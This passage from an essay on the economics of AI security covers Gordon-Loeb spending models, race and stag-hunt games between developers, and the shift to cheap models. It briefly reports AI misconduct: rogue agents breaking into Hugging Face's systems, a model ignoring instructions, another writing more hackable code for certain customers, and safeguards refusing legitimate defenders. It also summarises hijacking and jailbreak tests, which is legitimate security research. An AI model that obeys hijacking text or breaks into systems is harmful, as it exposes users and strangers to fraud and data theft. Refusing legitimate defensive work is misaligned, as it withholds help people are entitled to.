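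Gordon and Loeb leave out the advantage of being first, but it is easy to add. If every dollar of security work also delays the product enough to lose a dollar of sales, security costs the company twice as much. The company should then stop spending on security once another dollar would prevent less than two dollars of expected loss.

| Whose loss counts | Loss from a breach | Full cost of each security dollar | Best spending | Remaining risk |
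|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's, with delayed sales | $10 million | $2 | $347,000 | 8.9% |
| The company's | $10 million | $1 | $532,000 | 6.3% |
| Everyone's | $40 million | $1 | $1,165,000 | 3.2% |

The last row assumes that the delay costs society nothing, which is roughly right if customers buy from someone else in the meantime. If they have to go without something useful, part of the lost dollar is a real cost to society, and the level of security spending that is best for society is somewhat lower.

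A company has less reason to spend on security when customers can't see how good it is, because better security then earns it no extra profit. In the same calculation, if customers could see good security and each dollar spent on it brought in an extra 50 cents of profit, security would in effect be half price. Assuming no delay, the company would spend about $794,000, and the risk would fall to 4.5%.

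### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a company should never spend more on additional security than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without it. For the formula used here, the limit is 25%. The imaginary company expects to lose $4 million (40% of $10 million) without additional security, and its best spending is $532,000, or 13% of that expected loss.

For the ceiling to hold, the company must be risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million exactly like a certain loss of $1 million. It must also be able to buy security in small amounts, with no large fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for two families of formulas, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended it to every case in which the risk never rises with spending and is "log-convex". Log-convex means that each additional dollar removes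 no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. This is a natural assumption if a company buys the best-value protections first and each works independently of the others.

Lelarge's proof uses the ratio r of the best spending to the expected loss that remains after it. Under these conditions, the best spending is at most r × e^(−r) times the original expected loss, and r × e^(−r) has a maximum of 1/e, when r is 1.

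The ceiling can fail outside these conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) considered threats that a company can remove almost entirely for a fixed sum, and found cases where the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about the smoothness of the curve raised that to nearly 100%. Fixed costs can also push spending above the ceiling. If the imaginary company had to pay $1 million for new equipment before any other spending had an effect, the equipment would still be worth buying, and total spending would be 38% of the expected loss.

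Strong protection for model weights tends to require large, indivisible investments of this kind. Half of an isolated network offers little protection, so Gordon and Loeb's ceiling is a poor guide to what a frontier developer should spend on one. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also accounts for attackers who adapt how much they invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's calculation suggests.

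### When accepting risk is sensible

A company accused of weak security can reasonably reply that some risk is worth accepting. In the example, cutting the risk to 0.1% would cost $39.9 million, almost as much as the breach would cost everyone combined. That is $38.7 million more than the best level of spending for society, and the extra money would prevent only about $1.2 million in expected losses. The company could do far more good with that $38.7 million, perhaps even by spending it on other kinds of security.

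With these values of v and α, a company should buy no additional security if a breach would cost it less than $250,000. It can also make sense to spend nothing on a system that is very easy to break into. Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas describes systems that become extremely expensive to protect when they are highly vulnerable. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach is between roughly 10% and 70%.

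An agent with no good defence against prompt injection may be too expensive to secure, but a company can still reduce the risk in other ways. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant for simplicity, though they note that a company can sometimes reduce it by restricting who has access. Likewise, a company can keep an agent away from its customers' bank details, or wait before selling it.

These are good arguments against perfect security, but they don't justify the company's choice to spend only $532,000. Raising that to $1,165,000 would cost the company about $632,000 and reduce its own expected loss by only $316,000, so it is financially better off refusing. But the extra spending would also reduce other people's expected losses by $949,000, leaving society as a whole $632,000 better off, even with a remaining risk of 3.2%. The arguments justify the lower spending only when the people who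 bear the risk also save the money or have agreed to the trade-off. Strangers who receive fraudulent letters have not agreed to it, unlike a shop that knowingly buys a cheap chatbot to tell customers its opening hours.

A company can lose more from a breach than society does. If customers worth $5 million leave for a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the company loses, and society may lose very little. A company that fears for its reputation could therefore spend as much on security as society would want, or even more. But for the largest harms, society loses more than the company, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $20 billion disaster than a $2 billion one.

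### How little anyone knows about the losses

The example gives precise answers because its inputs are invented. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume their formulas match any real system. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which preceded the one by Bengio and colleagues, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so it relied on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

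Pinter chose numbers for the misalignment model by asking frontier language models for plausible values, which shows how little data there still is. Their central answers implied that AI agents would divert relatively little computing power and that the shared risk would add little to the problem, at least for now, but their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses. Pinter presents the exercise as a way to make assumptions explicit and says that real estimates would need careful statistical work.

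An error in estimating the loss has a less than proportional effect on the best spending, which depends on the square root of the loss. If the total loss were a hundred times as large, $1 billion instead of $10 million, the best spending would rise about twelvefold, from $532,000 to $6.2 million. An error about how well security works could push the best spending up or down. If each dollar were a tenth as effective as the company believed, the best spending would nearly double, to $1 million, and the remaining risk would be 20%. If each dollar were a hundredth as effective, the company should spend nothing.

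The calculation is least reliable for the harms people worry about most, such as a hostile state stealing a frontier model. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because people are not risk-neutral about disasters. Most would pay more than the expected loss to avoid one, as they do when they insure their homes. For such harms, the best level of spending for society is probably higher than the formula gives, but nobody can yet say by how much.

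## How competitors pull each other's security down, and when they do not

Even a company without rivals spends less on security than society would want, because other people bear part of the losses. Competition can increase this shortfall or sometimes reduce it. A two-player game is enough to show both effects.

### A game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B are about to launch similar AI agents. Each can finish its security work before release, or cut corners to save time and money. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars.

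| | B does the work | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A does the work | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A cuts corners | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B does the work, A earns $4 million by cutting corners and $3 million by doing the work too. If B cuts corners, A earns $2 million by also cutting corners and $1 million by doing the work. A therefore earns $1 million more by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both cut corners and earn $2 million each, when they could have earned $3 million each by doing the work. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because both companies would welcome a rule that made them both do the work.

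An agreement between them wouldn't hold, since each would still gain $1 million by breaking it. But if cutting corners carries an expected penalty of more than $1 million, doing the work becomes the better choice in both columns. The expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator who catches one offender in ten would need a fine of more than $10 million.

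The companies may also be able to punish each other if they compete for many years. Suppose B responds to any corner-cutting by cutting corners itself from then on. A would gain $1 million in the first year and lose $1 million in every later one, so it would not benefit overall as long as it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But B has to notice what A did, and outsiders can rarely tell how well a company guards its model weights.

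The incentives change if a company that cuts corners alone earns $2.5 million instead of $4 million, perhaps because some customers notice. If B does the work, A now earns more by doing it too, $3 million against $2.5 million. If B cuts corners, A still does better by cutting them. Both companies may therefore keep doing the work or both may keep cutting corners, depending on what they expect of each other. A should do the work if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above two in three, so with enough trust no fine is needed. This game is known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone if they doubt the others.

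### Why it matters which game companies are in

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cutting corners even when it knows its competitor is being careful, so an audit is useful only if someone punishes the offenders it finds. In a stag hunt, a company does better by being careful as long as its rivals are too, so an audit showing that they are may be enough. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may lead companies to sign pledges that none of them keeps. With the opposite mistake, companies may cut corners only because everyone has told them their rivals will.

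People who want their side to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, often describe a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each side's best choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing may not be in anyone's interest because the gains may be smaller than they look and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

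Executives' statements don't show whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. That fits a stag hunt, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer mutual restraint, which earns them $3 million each instead of $2 million. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a company would hold back if it were sure its rivals would and nobody could see its own conduct. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", which is mainly a worry in a prisoner's dilemma.

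### A race in which each team chooses once

The payoffs in these games are invented, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, derives its payoffs from a description of a race. In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

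A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams choose 20%. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and with five teams that happens a fifth of the time. Extra rivals therefore leave the reward for skimping unchanged while making it less likely that the team will pay for it.

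Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Suppose every team knows every team's capability, e is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. With two teams and μ equal to 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own. With five teams, the risk is 83% rather than 80%.

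The trade-off between safety and speed is built into the score. It is realistic for months of testing before release, but not for a classifier that adds less than 1% to a developer's computing bill. The teams also choose only once, so none can see a rival cutting corners and respond.

### Rivals who can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that keep developing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and further development risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. If another month of work would permanently raise a company's profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the work would instead raise profits by 1% and carry a 3% risk, the company wants to stop only if its rival does too, because otherwise the danger remains and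 the rival pulls ahead. The same two companies can therefore start with an incentive to race and later face something like a stag hunt.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain from continuing alone. If they find out slowly enough, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Distrust has a similar effect. When each company thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither could do better by changing its own plan. With moderate trust, the companies may stop immediately or never. In that case, faster detection can do harm, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

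Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the companies speed up and slow down as often as they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays level with it or behind it, and beyond that the danger can grow with the distance. The companies can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety or its rival to catch up. Which they do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

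- If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is moderate, racing and pacing both are.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. In the model, companies restrain themselves when the danger is high because a disaster would end their own profits. Most AI security failures wouldn't end the developer's profits. When a fraudster uses a jailbroken chatbot to cheat pensioners, the developer stays in business, so it faces a low-danger case, in which the model predicts racing.

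Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its latest models until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, though, each team chooses only once, so a trailing team can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. A company that can respond to what it sees may deter its rival from speeding up.

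Even this may fail if the prize is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that racing is the only rational strategy even when the shared risk is human extinction. In the same model, however, well-designed legal liability deters companies from releasing unsafe systems.

### How the number of competitors matters

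*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because staying out would leave the prize to someone else.

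Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the pressure. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research longer to catch up, but the developer collects its profits later and is less likely to win the commercial prize. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

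N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to 8.25% a month. Developers bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. A developer that arrives early takes the prize from the others, but for the industry as a whole it makes no difference who wins.

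| | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half their computing into capability. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so four developers can put 95% of their computing into capability and 5% into safety, with none for serving customers. The table also assumes that extra developers don't add to the danger unless they go faster. If each brings its own danger, an individual developer may slow down as others enter, although the total risk still rose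 in every case Gan calculated.

A developer that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability work only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan also raises the share of computing that every developer must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, which lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further, but developers respond by going faster because they gain less from delay once safety work is progressing well. Combining the same safety share with a common speed limit would bring the risk down to 4%. A security standard may therefore protect people less than its designers expect if companies can use its benefits to go faster.

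### Volunteers in a race

All these models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Of the 471 volunteers recruited online, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, worth one step forward, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

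In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

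The maximum risk determined what kind of game it was. The table shows average totals for players who make the same move in every round of an average-length race, and how often the volunteers played unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe player | Safe against an unsafe player | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
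| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At 10%, playing unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the totals form a stag hunt, so in principle trust alone could have kept both players safe, but they still played unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that players could switch. A player who plays unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of one who always plays safe, at very little risk.

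Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict their moves. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, added later, played unsafe more often on average, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for how each race had gone.

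The most robust predictor of an unsafe move in the study's main analysis was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. It nearly doubled the odds for a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race. Falling behind also made unsafe moves more likely when both players had just played safe. That result is weaker, because it was statistically significant when the analysis included each player's opening move (p = 0.048) but not when the opening move was left out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of falling behind was in the opposite direction.

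Even the opponent's influence looks less certain in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. The effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and the strongest predictor was the player's own last move. Players were less likely to make an unsafe move if their last one had been unsafe. This pattern was found by searching through the data and still needs a new experiment to confirm it.

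The results are still useful, if limited, evidence about companies. People with no investors, no careers at stake and £2 to win seem to have responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, so this behaviour doesn't require unusual greed or a ruthless industry. But the experiment had no group that played alone, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. A company's managers, lawyers and engineers may also restrain one another, and the company has a reputation to protect for years, whereas the volunteers were anonymous and met once. However, companies can leave much of the risk they create to strangers, which might make them less careful than the volunteers, who bore all the risk of their unsafe moves.

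### When competition raises security

In the race models, extra care costs a company speed and wins it no customers. Tsoy assumes that it saves money. Picture several travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one developer's model. A chatbot tells a customer something false about their right to cancel a booking, and the agency pays with a fine or a damaged reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns that follow one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas. Events then unfold in four steps:

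1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

At every step, each company chooses what will bring it the most profit, given what has already happened and what it expects to follow.

An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs per sale, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because another agency has lost them. Competing deployers therefore spend more on safety than they would if they aimed to maximise the industry's total profit.

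The size of the effect depends on the number of deployers, m, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. A deployer values a reduction in its costs more highly than the industry does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five deployers and γ equal to one half, the factor is 2.33. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, each deployer aims for about 53% more training than would maximise industry profit.

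That is a low bar, since a whole industry can profit from being careless. Tsoy also calculates the level that is best for companies and customers together, not counting the harm accidents do to customers. Deployers exceed this level only when competition is strong. Two deployers never do, and five do only if γ is above about 0.6.

Adding competitors does not necessarily raise security either. In Tsoy's formulas, going from two deployers to five, with γ still at one half, lowers the amount of training each deployer aims for by about 17%. Each deployer sells less, so it gains less from making every sale a little cheaper. The developer may make up for this, because its training improves every deployer's product at once, which gives it more reason to invest when it has many customers. With enough customers, it may do so much training that the deployers add none themselves.

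Even so, the developer may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit and each deployer keeps some of the gain. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates separately and doesn't want to pay for an improvement that its rivals will also get.

Tsoy assumes that the developer is not directly liable for accidents and that they do not damage its reputation. Relaxing this assumption does not necessarily increase safety training. If the law moved part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer would charge higher fees and do the same amount of safety training. New liability would increase safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it would mainly reduce the developer's profits, and with them its incentive to invest.

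In the two-company game, accidents of this kind work like the penalty for cutting corners. If they cost the careless company more than $1 million, both companies do the work without a regulator. This reasonably describes a shop whose hijacked agent leaks its customers' addresses, but not an agent that sends fraudulent emails to strangers, because the deployer may never pay for those. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Designs such as CaMeL violate that assumption because they prevent an agent from doing some tasks.

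The race models and Tsoy's model mostly cover different companies. In Tsoy's model, the deployers compete, and a single developer supplies them. Extending the model to several developers lowers the developers' fees and leaves the amount of safety training unchanged, but only if switching developers is costly for deployers. No developer gains by releasing first. The result is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't always lower security, but we can learn little from it about rivalry between frontier developers.

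### What a minimum standard does in Tsoy's model

A minimum standard for deployers has no effect if they already meet it. If they don't, they make up the difference, and the developer invests at least as much as before. Under a minimum standard for the developer, deployers may cut back their own training as the developer's model improves, but never by enough to lower the total. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining.

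A moderate minimum security standard for the developer can even raise the industry's total profit, because it makes the developer do the training that deployers wanted but failed to pay for. If the standard is too strict, deployers may go back to working without the model, or the developer may leave the market.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that measures a model's safety and fines large enough that nobody risks breaking the rule. Such an audit would be hard to design for prompt injection, because a regulator who chose too easy a test would have passed GPT-5.5.

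## Why companies buy cheap models with known weaknesses

Companies can choose among dozens of AI models, some of which cost a small fraction of what the best ones do, whereas the deployers in Tsoy's model all buy from one developer. A company that picks a cheap AI model may be accepting a higher chance that someone will hijack its agent. This can be rational, because the company keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the possible loss.

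### What a cheaper model saves

Prices per token can mislead because some models need far more tokens than others to finish a job, so the research firm Artificial Analysis compares models by their average cost per task on the same set of tasks. In July 2026, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the average was $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, $0.95 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and $0.04 for the most capable model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Fable cost almost three times as much as K3, which was only slightly less capable, and nearly seventy times as much as DeepSeek's model.

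A low price doesn't necessarily mean the developer skimped on security. Any cloud company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition keeps profit margins thin. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, one of its smaller models, while another company offered the same model for $0.18. Chinese developers also have trouble getting advanced chips, so they have worked hard to build models that need less computing power.

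Part of the price gap reflects a difference in ability. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In September 2025, CAISI had found a US model that matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less. Buyers who mainly want to save money can therefore often do so by choosing a weaker American model.

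### How many companies have switched

The saving can decide whether a small company survives. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, makes AI assistants that manage people's email and calendars. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Lindy was paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff of over two dozen. In June 2026 Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which was ten times cheaper. Crivello called the switch "a very, very simple business decision" and said it had saved millions of dollars.

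Crivello also said every founder he knew in AI had either switched to Chinese models or was thinking about it. NPR found at least one who hadn't switched, Jon Gordner, whose company Comment.io was a few weeks old. He said a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes, but he expected to look at Chinese models once American developers stopped subsidising their subscriptions.

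Larger companies were moving more slowly. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, August 2026) described several that were experimenting with these models. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, called open-weight models a top subject with clients but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Setting up an open-weight model costs money because someone has to choose it, arrange the hosting and test it thoroughly. The expense-management company Ramp, which can see what its business customers buy, described growth in spending on open-weight models as "marginal but meaningful".

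Figures from OpenRouter, an online marketplace that sells access to many models, suggest a much bigger shift. The Economist reports that in May 2026 OpenRouter's customers used the top American and top Chinese developers' models about equally. In June, American use rose by two-thirds and Chinese use tripled, which would put Chinese models ahead by 1.8 to 1. In July, *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) put the ratio above four to one and said Chinese models had taken the lead in February, rather than in May or June. The two counts may include different developers.

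Both figures can overstate the shift to cheap models because they count tokens rather than money or customers. If Chinese models process four times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, they receive only 29% of the spending. One customer running agents all night can also use more tokens than thousands of people using a chatbot. People who use a marketplace like OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to change models, and a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI doesn't appear in the figures. Ramp's spending data can understate the shift, because a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers may show up only as a slightly larger computing bill. Most likely, many start-ups had switched by the summer of 2026, but most large companies had not.

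A cheap and capable model does not automatically win customers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. But CAISI found that in its first month it had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the same period.

Some buyers switch for reasons other than price. When a US government order made Fable unavailable for about three weeks, companies that depended on it started looking for models they could get from several suppliers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, leading US models refused to analyse the data from the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese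 company Z.ai. This is only one case of a safeguard sending a legitimate customer to a competitor, but it gives developers a commercial reason to loosen their safeguards or find a better way of recognising defenders.

### What buyers could know about the risk

Buyers usually can't see how secure a model is, so they depend on published tests. In September 2025, CAISI published the first major government comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. In simulated tasks, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. The hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

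Anyone considering a DeepSeek model after that could have known that the company's earlier models were easy to hijack. They could not have known how DeepSeek V4 compared, because CAISI's May 2026 evaluation tested its ability and cost but not its security. Lindy moved to V4 the following month. NPR does not report whether Lindy tested V4 against prompt injection or added its own defences, but these precautions would matter most for a product like Lindy's, an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

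CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, did include a hijacking test. CAISI gave each agent a simulated office and hid attacks in its invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It started with 31 attacks that were publicly available online, and tested 12 combinations of four attacker goals and three routes for the hostile text (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each combination and each model, CAISI tried the attacks on one set of cases, picked the most successful, and measured its success on a separate set. A real attacker could rehearse in the same way, and could do so privately with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor a copy on someone else's computer.

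None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that creates attacks against a particular model, tests each one and searches for better ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, which included Kimi K2.6 and a version of DeepSeek V4, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one attacker goal and one route, with five runs. CAISI therefore wrote only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

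The perfect score on public attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because developers can train their models to resist published attacks. In the comparison with US models, CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers supply, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, as a buyer would download them. A buyer who added a good filter to GLM-5.2 might close some of the gap.

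Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding performance but published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's assessment came three weeks after the model's release, so buyers comparing suppliers before then had no security figures from Z.ai or the government.

Paying more for a model doesn't guarantee security either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models also tended to work on the less secure ones, though not the other way round. A company that uses a less secure model is therefore also exposed to attacks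 that people developed against more secure ones.

Price doesn't reliably predict how secure a model is. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a leaderboard for a 50-case test, lists attack success rates of 50% for GLM-5, 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% for Kimi K2.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. The cheap Kimi model did better than two expensive American ones. GLM-5 did worst, but its successor, GLM-5.2, did well in CAISI's test a few months later. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that Z.ai fixed the problem, but buyers shouldn't judge a model by its maker's previous one.

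### Tests since July 2026

Most of the later tests concern hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes did not test how easily an attacker could hijack K3.

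Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by early December it was the latest Chinese model on the list of published tests from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which should worry anyone planning to use it as an agent. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

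Another kind of weakness showed up in October. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, was 19% more likely to write hackable code when the prompt said the customer was a US defence contractor. Whatever the cause, a company that tested the model only with neutral prompts would have missed it.

### What running the model yourself solves

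People worry about three separate problems with cheap Chinese models, though they often conflate them: weak resistance to attack, missing safeguards and the risk of sending data to China. Running the model on one's own servers addresses only the last.

Companies can protect their data by running an open-weight model themselves. If a law firm runs DeepSeek V4 in its own building, its clients' documents never leave the building. Many companies get most of the same benefit by paying an American company to host the model. For data privacy, an open-weight model can even be safer than a closed American one, because the firm doesn't have to send its documents to any developer. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in heavily regulated industries, where keeping data on site matters.

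Moving a model from a server in Beijing to one in Boston does not protect it against hostile emails. If it tends to obey instructions hidden in what it reads, it can still send the company's files to an attacker. The buyer has to deal with this by testing the model, adding defences or limiting what the agent can do.

Missing safeguards mostly endanger people other than the buyer. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's software, without openly malicious wording, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so hosting it privately makes this problem worse, if anything.

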